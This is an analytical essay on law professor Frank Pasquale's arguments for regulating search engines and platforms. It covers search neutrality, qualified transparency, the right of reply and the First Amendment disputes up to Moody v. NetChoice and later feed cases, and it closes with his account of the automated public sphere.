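# Frank Pasquale on the automated public sphere and platform power

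## The case for regulating search engines, 2006 to 2011

Frank Pasquale is an American law professor who writes about private firms that use secret software to rank people and information. He teaches at Cornell and earlier held posts at Seton Hall, the University of Maryland and Brooklyn Law School. Before that he practised antitrust and intellectual property law at Arnold & Porter. His best-known book, *The Black Box Society* (2015), is about hidden algorithms in search, finance and reputation, and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is about automation in the professions. Search engines were his first major subject. From 2006 on he argued that a company that decides what people find online exercises a kind of public power, and that someone outside the company must be able to check how it uses that power. Much of his later work on social networks and automated media extends that claim.

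### Rank, and the law around it

A search engine keeps an index, an organised record of much of the web. When someone types a query, a ranking algorithm (the software that decides which items a user sees and in what order) sorts the matching pages by hundreds of signals, including links from other sites. People rarely look far down the list. Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, cites a 2004 Pew survey in which the average visitor went through 1.8 pages of results. He also describes the case of 2bigfeet.com, a shop selling men's shoes in large sizes. In November 2003, just before the Christmas season, Google changed its algorithm and the shop dropped off the first page for queries such as "big shoes". Its owner, Neil Moncrief, tried several times to reach Google and said he never got a response. Google said he might have hired a consultant who broke its rules, but it would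 not say precisely what the rules were.

American law offered Moncrief little help. Antitrust law allows a company to be a monopoly but forbids it to collude, or to gain or keep a monopoly by illicit means. The usual test is whether consumers lose through higher prices or worse products, so a shoe seller who loses his customers to another shoe seller has no obvious claim. Two other duties, common carriage and net neutrality, did not apply to search engines. Common carriage, the older idea, requires carriers such as telephone companies to serve everyone on fair and equal terms. Net neutrality extends that duty to broadband providers, which should not block or slow lawful sites, or sell a fast lane to those who can pay.

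Two other laws protected search engines directly. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. It also covers search engines, so someone defamed by a high-ranking page can sue the page's writer but not the search engine that directed readers to it. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging speech, and Google had persuaded lower courts that a ranking is an opinion and therefore counts as speech.

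Google was campaigning for net neutrality because it feared that broadband carriers would favour some websites over others. Pasquale proposed holding Google to the same standard. Under this principle, which came to be called search neutrality, a dominant search engine should not secretly favour its own services or partners, or arbitrarily demote others.

### Why users cannot keep a search engine honest

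Pasquale set out the reasoning most compactly on 15 July 2008, before a task force of the House Judiciary Committee, while Congress was examining deals between the large search companies. *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online* (Pasquale, 2008) responds to the standard argument that users will leave a search engine that cheats. He grants that this worked around 2000, when competitors overtook engines that systematically put paid listings first, but argues that four features of the market had made a repeat unlikely by 2008.

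One barrier to new search engines is the secrecy of the leader's algorithm. A patent holder has to publish the invention and the patent expires, but a trade secret can last for ever, so a newcomer must build from nothing what the leader already has. Pasquale compares this to the cost of laying track before one can run a railway. Another barrier is that engines improve with use. If a hundred people search for alternatives to Microsoft Word and all click the third result, the engine can move that result to the top the next day. An engine with fewer users improves more slowly. Licensing is a third barrier, because if the owners of books, video and other material can charge for the right to index it, only the richest engine will have a complete index. Finally, people tend to stay with the engine they know, especially once it has adapted its results to them.

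The evidence for these claims was uneven. How an engine learns from use is easy to understand. The argument about licences depended on when an engine needed one, which courts had not yet settled, and Pasquale acknowledges that nobody had satisfactorily measured how hard it was to switch. His forecast still held up. He expected "one dominant firm and a handful of smaller players" to persist, and an American court has since found that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. But according to KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, that case centres on Google's payments to be the default search engine. Those payments are not among his four features, though they exploit the habit he described.

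Pasquale argues that search is a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it. This makes weak competition matter more, because users often cannot see when an engine is treating them badly. A user looking for a particular shop will notice if it is missing, but a user who searches for "running shoes" will not notice that the best shop has slipped from third place to ninetieth, and has no reason to compare dozens of results across engines to find out.

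Pasquale's more original argument is that consumer discipline assumes people know what they want and can tell whether they got it, when many searches are attempts to find out what to think. He saved Google's results for "net neutrality" in October 2006 and April 2008, and the vast majority of the unpaid links led to organisations in favour of it, which was also Google's position. He does not claim that Google rigged the list. Perhaps most internet users favoured net neutrality, or perhaps the algorithm gave extra weight to university sites. But he argues that people who had no opinion on net neutrality before searching could not have used one to test the results, and may well have formed their opinion from those results.

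The harm often falls on someone other than the searcher. If a small, easily replaced shop disappears from the rankings, searchers buy elsewhere and feel no loss, while the shopkeeper bears all of it. Economists call such costs externalities. Pasquale thinks the term captures only part of the problem, because whether a powerful firm has treated the shopkeeper arbitrarily is a question of fairness even if shoppers don't care.

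He works the difficulty through with an invented case about YouTube, which Google bought in 2006. Suppose that for certain video queries YouTube always fills the first thirty results, although a rival site demonstrably has more relevant material. The rival complains, and Google might give any of four explanations:

- YouTube's videos have more comments, and the algorithm gives weight to comments.
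- Searchers click on YouTube's videos more often.
- YouTube's videos have passed through a copyright filter, so they are less likely to infringe the rights of the media companies that are Google's partners.
- Google is pushing down material from companies which, like Viacom, sue it for copyright infringement.

Counting comments and clicks is an ordinary judgement of quality, favouring filtered video is at least partly a service to business partners, and demoting litigants is retaliation. From outside, all three look the same because each puts YouTube at the top and the rival somewhere below. The rival can count the comments under a video but cannot see how much weight Google gives them, and Google keeps the record of clicks on its own computers.

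Google also could not simply publish how it ranks videos. Once rivals knew that comments and clicks raised a video's rank, they would manufacture both. If Google announced that it preferred filtered video, some users would leave for less restrictive sites, as many left the music service Napster when it began to filter. Pasquale concedes these problems, and his proposals take them into account.

### The remedies

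The most ambitious proposal came from an article Pasquale wrote with Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas. A working version, *Federal Search Commission* (2007), is dated 23 July 2007, and critics responded within weeks, long before the Cornell Law Review published the article. The commission's name echoes the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone and broadcasting companies, and Pasquale told Congress that search would eventually need a similar body. The article itself is more tentative. In *Federal Search Commission*, Bracha and Pasquale (2008) put a question mark after the name, and in their abstract they call for "an ongoing conversation on search engine regulation." They also claim that the First Amendment does not rule out such regulation and that regulation need not expose important trade secrets.

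Pasquale argues against leaving the matter to antitrust because the antitrust agencies cannot weigh most of his concerns. When Google took over the advertising firm DoubleClick, privacy groups objected to the combined store of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, replied in December 2007 that it had no authority to block a merger on grounds other than harm to competition. Pasquale does acknowledge a case that favors relying on antitrust. In 2008, the Justice Department's suspicion was widely thought to have ended a planned advertising venture between Google and Yahoo.

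Pasquale also proposed several more immediate measures for Congress. One would require a dominant engine to give access to its archives and indices on nondiscriminatory terms, much as a carrier must open its lines. He did not name a price or say who would qualify. The rule would directly address the barrier to entry if it let competing engines build on Google's index, but it would not have helped Moncrief, whose problem was his rank, if it only guaranteed websites a place in the index.

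Pasquale also proposed a ban on stealth marketing. Broadcasters have long had to tell listeners when someone has paid for a record to be played, and in 2002 the FTC wrote to search companies recommending that they clearly separate paid placements from other results. Pasquale wanted the rule to cover business relationships as well as advertisements. If Google's partners in its Android phone alliance rose in the unpaid results because they were partners, Google would have to disclose it. Such a rule would have little effect, though, unless someone could inspect the algorithm to check that companies were complying.

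Qualified transparency is the disclosure of a secret algorithm to a trusted regulator, court or auditor, but not to the public. The 2008 version relies mainly on courts. A judge issues a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers or experts see confidential material but forbids them to pass it on. Pasquale pointed out that a judge had already found such an order adequate when the government sought information about Google's searches. In the YouTube case, an expert would read the ranking code under the order and report which of the four explanations was true, without the rival learning how to fake comments.

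Two years later Pasquale had lost faith in litigation. Few plaintiffs can afford to decipher Google's algorithm, and every new court would have to start over. So he proposed a permanent Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council, where engineers and programmers would work beside lawyers. An intermediary, or platform, is a firm that connects people who publish with people who look for content. The council would follow up complaints and start its own inquiries. Its experts might inspect the secret material in a reading room over several days without taking any of it away. The council would refer cases it could not settle to the FTC if they concerned search engines, and to the FCC if they concerned broadband carriers. He also wanted continuous monitoring, because companies do not keep all their data and agencies that start learning a technology only after a dispute tend to be too late.

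Pasquale drew on varied models for his council. The advertising industry's own complaints body, which refers unresolved cases to the FTC, had a compliance rate above 95 percent. France's data protection authority can inspect premises. He cited the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government requests for secret surveillance, as evidence that an outside body can handle sensitive material safely. The court is an awkward example because it normally hears only the government's side, and its ability to keep secrets doesn't show that an overseer will press the party it oversees. Pasquale did not decide whether his council should be public or private.

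The remaining remedy, a right to reply to a search result, is the one an ordinary user would have seen. In *Asterisk Revisited*, Pasquale explains it with two invented claimants. One is a man named Xavier Hollidayly, whose search results are all hostile opinions or mistaken accusations. The other is the firm that owns the trademark Flanakapan Popsicles, a search for which returns only links to a competitor. Each could have the search engine place an asterisk on the results page, linking to a page that gives their side.

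A real episode from 2004 shows how this would work. A Google search for the word "jew" returned Jew Watch, an antisemitic website. Google called the result offensive but left it in place, saying that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes", as quoted in H2O, a series of open casebooks. With a right of reply, Jew Watch would have kept its rank, but readers would have found an answer next to it. Google voluntarily did something similar when it added a link above the results to a note explaining them. Pasquale's proposal would turn that voluntary step into an entitlement, but it leaves a gap when a search term names a group. Xavier Hollidayly is the obvious person to reply on his own behalf, but somebody would have to choose who speaks for the millions of people named by "jew".

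James Grimmelmann (2007) criticized the proposal in *Don't Censor Search*. He credited Pasquale with answering bad speech with more speech, where others wanted to delete results. But he argued that a legal right to appear on a results page is valuable, and that the wrong people would claim it. He asked whether George W. Bush could put an asterisk on every progressive blog, and thought spammers would consider changing their names to "Cheap Mortgage" to get onto the first page. He also feared that one compulsory form of correction would crowd out better ones that search engines might invent. A regulator could address the spam problem with rules on who may claim the right, but those rules would need an adjudicator, which would make the remedy much more burdensome than it had first appeared, when it seemed the least burdensome of those proposed.

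### The critics

The two men agreed about the stakes. Grimmelmann's *The Google Dilemma* uses the same query as one of five case studies of why rankings matter. The critics doubted that there was a wrong to correct, or a standard to correct it by.

In *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, Eric Goldman objected that Bracha and Pasquale had concentrated on engines that deliberately and manually suppress a particular site for illegitimate reasons, but offered little evidence that any engine did so. He wrote that they might have built "a strong theoretical construct to attack a non-existent practice". Bracha conceded the factual point at once in an email exchange, which Goldman published in *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation* (2007), and called the signs of targeted discrimination "anecdotal at best". But he saw the lack of evidence as the problem, because nobody can find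 out what happens while engines keep their methods secret and courts dismiss the complaints that might have revealed the facts. He said somebody should investigate first and then decide whether to act.

This is a good argument for inspection but not for anything more, since not knowing what Google does is no evidence that it does wrong. Goldman's objection is stronger against the article than against the congressional testimony. In the YouTube example, a general rule about comments is enough to push a rival far down the results, without anyone singling it out by hand. 2bigfeet.com likewise fell in the rankings because of a general change to the algorithm.

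Goldman also suggested replacing "search engine" with "newspaper editor" throughout the article to see whether anything changed. Readers do not know how editors choose the front page either, and no agency inspects them. Bracha replied that a handful of firms controlled search, a concentration he thought greater than that of the press. He added that search companies call themselves mere conduits when they want immunity for other people's content, and cannot then claim an editor's freedom when someone questions their rankings. In the final reply, Goldman said the argument that newspapers in the 1970s were less concentrated than search was weak, given local markets and how easily a reader could switch. He also predicted that the public would soon see search engines as active mediators of content. If he was right about the public, the conduit argument would weaken over time and the dispute would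 become one about free speech.

The comparison with net neutrality also drew criticism. *“Search Neutrality” and Network Neutrality* (2012) stresses that telephone and cable networks grew up under regulation that guaranteed a return on their capital, while Google began as a small private venture. On this view, the public may impose duties on carriers because it helped pay for their networks. Pasquale had partly answered this in his 2010 article, arguing that the large intermediaries also grew with the help of legal privileges, chiefly the immunities Congress gave them in the 1990s, and that some reporting duties were "a small price to pay" for those privileges. Immunity from lawsuits is a real subsidy, but every competitor that Google beat had it too.

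Grimmelmann's later objection is more fundamental than any of these. Unlike a telephone company, which can treat all calls alike, a search engine would be useless if it treated all pages alike, because users come to it for a judgement that some pages are better than others. Every ranking is therefore a preference, and there is no neutral order from which to measure a departure. In 2012 Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright raised practical objections from the perspective of law and economics. They argued that antitrust law gives Google no general duty to help its rivals, that regulating the unpaid results would do unintended damage, and that neither a Federal Search Commission nor the other proposed schemes were workable. The YouTube case supports them to some extent. Even if the inspectors established that comments explain YouTube's thirty places, they would still have to decide whether comments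 should count for less, and by how much, and Pasquale's early work offers no principle for deciding this.

By 2011 Pasquale's answer was that neutrality can mean disclosure and auditing. On this reading, the company states how its search engine treats its subsidiaries and partners, and an auditor checks whether the code matches that statement. This greatly weakens Grimmelmann's objection, since the auditor can identify a false statement without knowing which video deserves first place. It also somewhat weakens Manne and Wright's objection, because the auditor does not redesign anything.

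Under this approach, an honest engine could still rank results as it liked. If Google announced that it put YouTube first because it owned YouTube, it would pass the audit, and the rival would be no better off. The public would also have to trust the auditor, because readers who cannot judge a ranking cannot judge a confidential inspection of one. The audit is therefore itself a credence good, and Pasquale's own footnotes cite a scholar who doubts that a government-designated body would reliably protect the public in such a role. To help the rival, the law would need a rule about which preferences are wrong even when the firm discloses them. Crane recounts in *After Search Neutrality* that the FTC declined to create such a rule under antitrust law when it closed its Google investigation on 3 January 2013. European legislators later adopted rules against self-preferencing, a platform's practice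 of ranking its own products above those of rivals.

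## Free speech claims and platform neutrality, 2011 to 2016

By 2011 Pasquale was asking for disclosure and auditing, which assumes that the government may inspect a ranking and act on what it finds. Google disputed that assumption. While the FTC was investigating whether the company favoured its own services in search, Google commissioned a paper from Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at UCLA, and Donald Falk, a lawyer in private practice. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012) argued that a results page is the search company's own speech. In a post of the same title on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh said he wrote the paper "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic".

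Volokh and Falk, like Goldman, compare a search engine to a newspaper editor. Software sorts the results, but engineers wrote the software and decided what it should count as useful. Google's early decision to count links from other sites, for example, was a judgement about what makes a page valuable. Volokh and Falk extend the argument to antitrust law. Newspapers could print television listings even if that hurt TV Guide, so they argue that Google may put its own local reviews above Yelp's. If they were right, the government could not order Google to change its ranking even after proving that the ranking harmed competition.

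The FTC's stated reasons for closing the search-bias part of its Google investigation in January 2013 concerned competition. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them rather than to exclude rivals. Google usually tested the effect of showing its own specialised results, and moved them down when a high position made the page worse for users. Click data suggested that users benefited, and competing engines had made similar changes. Google had also pushed all but one or two comparison-shopping sites off the first page for shopping queries, and those sites lost a lot of traffic. The commissioners thought even this could reasonably count as an improvement, because the first page then showed a greater variety of websites.

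Pasquale (2016), in *Platform Neutrality*, calls this justification "little more than a page of assurances" and complains that the Commission did not release details of its evidence, tests or standards. The complaint is fair, because the FTC reported that its staff had reviewed more than nine million pages of documents and that its economists had analysed traffic and clicks, but it published no figures from those analyses. The complaint is also awkward for Pasquale, because the investigation, in which officials saw the secret material and the public saw only their conclusion, came close to his own remedy of qualified transparency.

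He also suggests that Google's First Amendment argument, which the decision does not mention, perhaps influenced the result. This is conjecture. The argument may have influenced someone, but documents that have since come out show that the agency had enough other reasons to drop the case. In an internal memorandum of August 2012, staff at the FTC (2012) called the favouring of Google's own services "a close call" and did not recommend a complaint about it, though they recommended action on other practices. After the agency accidentally released part of the memorandum, Ramirez, Brill and Ohlhausen responded in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* that the decision on search had followed the advice of the agency's competition and economics bureaus and its general counsel. Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* lists some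 litigation risks that worried the staff, including doubts about whether Google's monopoly would last and case law that was inconclusive at best.

### Conduit or speaker

Platform neutrality extends search neutrality to social networks, app stores and other large intermediaries. The principle is that they should not distort commerce or public debate merely through their size, network power or surveillance. Pasquale wants to enforce this through antitrust, consumer protection and privacy law, and argues that such laws often help people to speak. For instance, someone may hesitate to join a mental illness support group on Facebook if a data broker could later use data about her membership, so banning companies from selling that data would make her freer to join.

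*The Black Box Society*, published the year before, returns to the secrecy of search companies' code and data. It also notes that Germany, Argentina and Japan have required Google to change results that defamed people or misled users, so a legal duty to do so is not unworkable in itself.

The central charge in *Platform Neutrality* is that search companies describe themselves differently to suit the lawsuit. Bracha had already made this charge in 2007. When someone sues over defamation or copyright, the company calls itself a conduit that carries other people's words as a telephone company carries calls. Section 230 protects it against the defamation claim, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects it against the copyright claim if it takes down infringing material on request. When a business complains about its rank, the same company calls itself a speaker with a constitutional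 right to arrange its results as it likes. Pasquale thinks the courts miss the inconsistency because each dispute reaches them as a separate problem of copyright, privacy or free speech.

Google's statements support Pasquale. In 2004 it defended the Jew Watch result as the product of an objective formula. In 2012 Volokh and Falk wrote that Google had never guaranteed neutral results, and that ranking involves much subjective judgement.

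Pasquale proposes that lawmakers make each company accept both the rights and the responsibilities of one role. He takes the idea from work on tax, where companies have reason to value their patents low when moving them between subsidiaries and high when suing over them. But a company can combine the two roles more easily than it can reconcile two valuations of one patent. A bookshop chooses its stock without vouching for every sentence in it, and Section 230 protects sites whether they remove posts or leave them up. A search engine that had to be a pure conduit could not rank anything. If it had to answer for every page it listed, it would probably drop the risky ones, and small publishers would suffer first. The charge of inconsistency is more convincing when both descriptions concern the same act, as when Google presents a ranking first as the output of a neutral formula and then as its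 opinion.

### The precedents

American courts had already decided how far the government may regulate newspapers, broadcasters and cable companies, and both sides drew on those cases.

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Associated Press v. United States (1945) | A news agency has no First Amendment exemption from antitrust law. |
| Lorain Journal v. United States (1951) | A newspaper may not try to protect a monopoly by refusing advertisers who also use a rival radio station. |
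| Red Lion v. FCC (1969) | The FCC may make broadcasters give a right of reply to people they criticise. |
| Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974) | A state may not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it has criticised. |
| Turner v. FCC (1994 and 1997) | The government may make cable companies carry local broadcast stations. |
| Langdon v. Google (2007) | Google may refuse advertisements that accuse American officials of corruption and China of atrocities. |
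| Zhang v. Baidu (2014) | Plaintiffs may not sue a search engine over its choice of which political ideas to promote. |

The judge in Langdon treated Google like the newspaper in Miami Herald. Pasquale replies that the Miami Herald was one of hundreds of American newspapers, while Google dominates search in the United States and much of Europe. A newspaper also writes most of what it prints and has an editorial voice, whereas a search engine, like a cable company, mostly arranges what others have made. He therefore places Google closer to the companies in Red Lion and Turner.

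Volokh and Falk had already answered much of this. In Turner, the Court said that a cable company could cut a channel off from a household, but that a newspaper has no such power even if it is a local monopoly. Someone who dislikes Google's results can open another search engine. Pasquale responds that most people lack the time and inclination to compare services. That is plausible, but the Turner ruling relied on physical control of the connection, which is stronger than the control a company gets from its users' habits.

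The two antitrust cases help Pasquale more, though Volokh and Falk read them narrowly. In Associated Press, the Court noted that the order did not force anyone to publish what they thought should not be published. In Lorain Journal, the newspaper turned advertisers away because they dealt with a competitor, regardless of what their advertisements said. Google would be doing the same if it demoted a site because its owner had advertised on Bing. It would be harder to challenge Google for putting Google Maps first because its engineers prefer it, since that is a judgement about content, even if a self-interested one. The cases show that speakers are not immune from antitrust law, but they give much less support to an order dictating what Google ranks first.

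Pasquale also offers a scale of expressiveness to show that some media rules threaten speech more than others. From most to least expressive, it runs in print from a single article to a chain of newspapers to a holding company that owns several chains, and in television from a programme to a channel to a cable network. A law dictating the view a newspaper article takes would plainly violate free speech, while a law stopping one company from owning more than thirty percent of newspaper chains would not, and might help free speech. He puts search engines and social networks beyond the least expressive end because they mostly connect audiences with other people's content.

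The scale works for ownership rules, but it sorts companies by size, while the threat to speech depends on what a rule regulates. Google's parent company may be as inexpressive as any holding company, but a rule about ranking would apply to the results page. Google's engineers compose that page and readers see it, so it is closer to a newspaper's front page than to a shareholding.

### Must-carry duties

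Pasquale's strongest use of Turner is to argue for must-carry rules, which oblige a distributor to carry certain content. He builds on a proposal by the Canadian legal scholar Jennifer Chandler that dominant search engines should index every publicly available site, and would add a presumption that dominant app stores accept apps. He also suggests that Congress could grant legal immunities only to companies that give a hearing and an explanation to any site they remove entirely from their index.

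Pasquale bases his case on capacity. Regulators once justified broadcasting rules by the shortage of channels, and critics later said that cable and the internet had ended both the shortage and the need for rules. Pasquale instead uses abundance to argue for rules, because companies that boast to shareholders of almost endless content cannot also complain that they have no room. One more app uses a tiny part of their storage, and if the cost is significant, the app's maker can pay it, with a reasonable profit for the store. He adds that requiring a store to carry an app silences nobody, because "Adding one option does not automatically push out others."

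An index or an app catalogue can add an entry without displacing another, but the top of a results page can't. Volokh and Falk point out that the first page shows only a "tiny fraction" of the relevant material, and the FTC found that Google's own boxes sometimes pushed other results "below the fold", where users have to scroll to see them. The comparison-shopping sites that lost their traffic were still in Google's results, on a later page. A duty to index them would not have helped, and a duty to show them on the first page would have pushed another site off it. The case for must-carry is therefore good where exclusion is total, as when Apple refuses an app that iPhone users cannot easily get elsewhere. Applying must-carry to ranking would still require deciding which sites deserve the top places.

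### Moody v. NetChoice and after

Eight years later the speech argument reached the Supreme Court. In 2021 Florida and Texas, where many Republicans believed that social media companies were silencing conservatives, had passed laws limiting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law forbade them to remove or demote a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged each law as a whole. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

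Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave firm guidance on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The companies make expressive choices when they use their content standards to choose and order posts, and a state may not override those choices to produce a better balance of views. Kagan wrote that individual messages may come from others, "but the larger offering is the platform's". This undercuts the demand that a company choose one role, because a selection can be the company's own expression even when other people wrote the items in it. The opinion also weakens Pasquale's attempt to distinguish Miami Herald by the number of newspapers. Kagan noted that the Court in that case had spent six pages on complaints about the power of a few media owners, and that these complaints "made no difference" to the outcome.

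Other parts of his argument survived. The Supreme Court said that the government may enforce competition law to protect access to many sources. It explained Turner as such a case because the must-carry rules were meant to keep local broadcasters in business, not to balance opinion. A rule against burying competitors is therefore more likely to be upheld than a rule requiring fair coverage of candidates.

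The majority also said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", with no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether the First Amendment applies in the same way when an algorithm only shows each person what it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a human has made any expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, raised a point close to Pasquale's when he objected that the majority had accepted the companies' account of their algorithms even though the companies refused to disclose how those algorithms work.

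Lawyers disagreed at once about how far the ruling went. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, read it as protecting only the enforcement of content guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, called the majority opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online". In August 2024 a federal appeals court reached a conclusion that Pasquale would have welcomed in Anderson v. TikTok, a suit by a mother whose ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not cover them, because it protects companies only from liability for what others say.

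The main test of the open question has been NetChoice's challenge to a 2024 California law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected most of NetChoice's claims. According to The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that whether a feed is expressive depends heavily on the facts. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* quotes the court as saying that Moody "left open the outer limits" of which feeds count as expressive. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) objected that the judges had narrowed Moody without offering a workable test in its place.

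In August 2026 the trial judge, Edward Davila, again refused to block the law and went further, holding that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of the users' own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Companies had long defended themselves by saying that they only reflected what users wanted, but here the judge used much the same description to deny them constitutional protection. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, attacked the ruling for protecting a decision to block a post but not a decision to recommend one. The objection has force, since the same feed usually does both. The dispute has returned to the Ninth Circuit, where law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, have argued that recommendations are protected (MediaPost, 2026,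 *Watchdogs, Experts*).

Content moderation remains well protected. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*, reports that the Florida trial judge, Robert Hinkle, reaffirmed that protection in June 2026, although he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. Search is probably closer to moderation than to Davila's mirror. A results page responds to the user's query, but it also applies general judgements about quality, such as how much a link from another site should count. If so, Pasquale's proposals for ranking would still meet most of the resistance that Volokh and Falk predicted, except where the proposals rest on competition.

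Chatbots raise Barrett's question about AI more sharply. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a lawsuit proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had used its chatbot heavily. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The conduit defence is also harder to make for a chatbot than for a search engine, because no outside publisher wrote the answer.

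## The automated public sphere, 2016 to 2020

Most of Pasquale's early examples were businesses that had lost their place in a ranking. The 2016 American presidential election turned his attention to voters. In January 2017 he published a short essay, *Duped by the Automated Public Sphere*. A much longer version, *The Automated Public Sphere* (Pasquale, 2017), followed later that year. Sætnan, Schneider and Green (2018) included the longer version in their collection *The Politics and Policies of Big Data*. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to Germany's Left Party, published it in German as *Der automatisierte öffentliche Raum*.

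The title borrows the term "public sphere" from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used it for the spaces in which citizens form political opinion through discussion. In 1962 he described how mass media, influenced by companies and governments, had changed that process, and called the change a structural transformation. Pasquale argues that a second transformation has been under way since the 1990s. Facebook and Google have automated choices that newspaper editors and television managers used to make, and their software makes those choices for profit.

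An argument that the public sphere has deteriorated depends on what it was like before. Data & Society (2016), a research institute, notes that critics think the public sphere Habermas described never existed and would have excluded many people even in its ideal form. This is a smaller problem for Pasquale, who compares the platforms with late twentieth-century newspapers and broadcasters and admits that those failed in 2016 too. Habermas later took up the question, and Susen (2023), in *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, discusses his inquiry into a "further structural transformation".

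### How false stories get ahead

Pasquale's explanation starts with ranking. A feed favours posts that have already drawn attention, or that match the profile of some group of users, because people are likely to click on and share them. A post's truth affects its ranking only if it affects whether people click.

The more people share a story, the more Facebook earns from advertising, whatever the story's merits. By Pasquale's figures, Facebook and Google together took about 75 percent of the $73 billion that advertisers spent online in the United States. Newspapers, which pay people to check stories, were losing income while the platforms gained it.

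Facebook and Google's fast mobile format made all news stories look alike, so readers could no longer use a page's design as a clue to its credibility. An article from the "Denver Guardian", a newspaper that does not exist, could look as authoritative as a prize-winning investigation in the New York Times.

Finally, organised groups learn how the software works. Automated accounts, or bots, can retweet one another until they fill the top replies to a candidate's tweet, or flood a hashtag so that nobody can use it for discussion. Advertisers can test many versions of a message on people without their knowledge and keep the one that works best. Pasquale does not think Google or Facebook had a political programme of their own. He argues that users could adjust for an open bias but have no defence against a tool that any determined group can manipulate.

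### What the cases establish

The profit motive is the best documented part of this account. A Macedonian teenager produced a stream of invented stories about Hillary Clinton to earn advertising money. The researchers Bence Kollanyi, Phil Howard and Samuel Woolley estimated that bots wrote tens of thousands of the tweets posted during the second presidential debate, but their estimate doesn't show whether those tweets persuaded anyone.

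Pasquale also writes that Facebook directly helped Donald Trump's campaign try to discourage African-Americans from voting. He presents this as fact, and in the longer essay he cites an online article about the campaign's advertising. Even if the article is entirely accurate, it does not show how many people stayed home because of the advertisements.

In one of Pasquale's two cases involving violence, a man fired a rifle in a Washington pizza restaurant in December 2016 because of a false story that connected it to Clinton and a child abuse ring. The link between the story and the shooting is strong. However, the story's origin in a white supremacist's tweet is only reported, and nobody has shown that the gunman found the story through an algorithm rather than through friends or a radio programme.

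The other case is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people in a historically black church in South Carolina in 2015. Roof said that he had searched Google for "black on white crime", that the first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and that he had never been the same since. Pasquale writes only that the results reportedly helped to shape Roof's racism. The only evidence for their effect is Roof's own account, and the wording of his query suggests he was already looking for such material, so it is unclear whether a different first result would have changed him or whether he would have scrolled past it.

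The cases are therefore much stronger evidence that the system rewards falsehood than that it swings elections or leads people to kill. Not all of Pasquale's remedies depend on proving those effects. Suspicion is enough to justify requiring a company to keep records, while banning content requires better proof.

### Labels, replies and bans

Pasquale was unsure who should enforce his six remedies. The abstract of *The Automated Public Sphere* calls on consumer protection and media regulators to intervene, but another version replaces the media regulators with competition authorities. The choice matters because he had long complained that American antitrust agencies could not consider harms to public debate, and free speech lawyers fear a media regulator with power over content.

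One remedy would require search engines to label hate-driven results and explain why they rank where they do, as Google once did voluntarily for Jew Watch. The label could link to a history of the group behind the page, so that a reader who came across the Council of Conservative Citizens would learn what its harmless name conceals. Google preferred to adjust its software. Roberts (2016) reported one such change in December 2016 in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm*. A month later, Pasquale found that seven of the top ten results for "Was the Holocaust real?" were still denial sites.

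As a second remedy, Pasquale revives his proposal for a right of reply for people and groups defamed in search results, with more staff to judge complaints. Google maintained that it did not want human judgement to interfere with its algorithms. Pasquale answers that engineers and human testers worked at length even on its spelling suggestions, so adding a few more people would not be a great burden. This shows that human judgement is compatible with Google's methods, but a spelling rule can be approved once and applied to millions of searches, while each defamation complaint needs its own decision.

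Pasquale would also ban some content. He points to French and German bans on certain Nazi sites and memorabilia, and suggests that legislators study the law on incitement to genocide when drafting a rule against speech that creates a clear danger of mass violence. He offers this as a fallback for when a ranking is too complex for anyone to explain. The reasoning is odd, since a call for genocide is equally dangerous whether or not anyone can explain its ranking.

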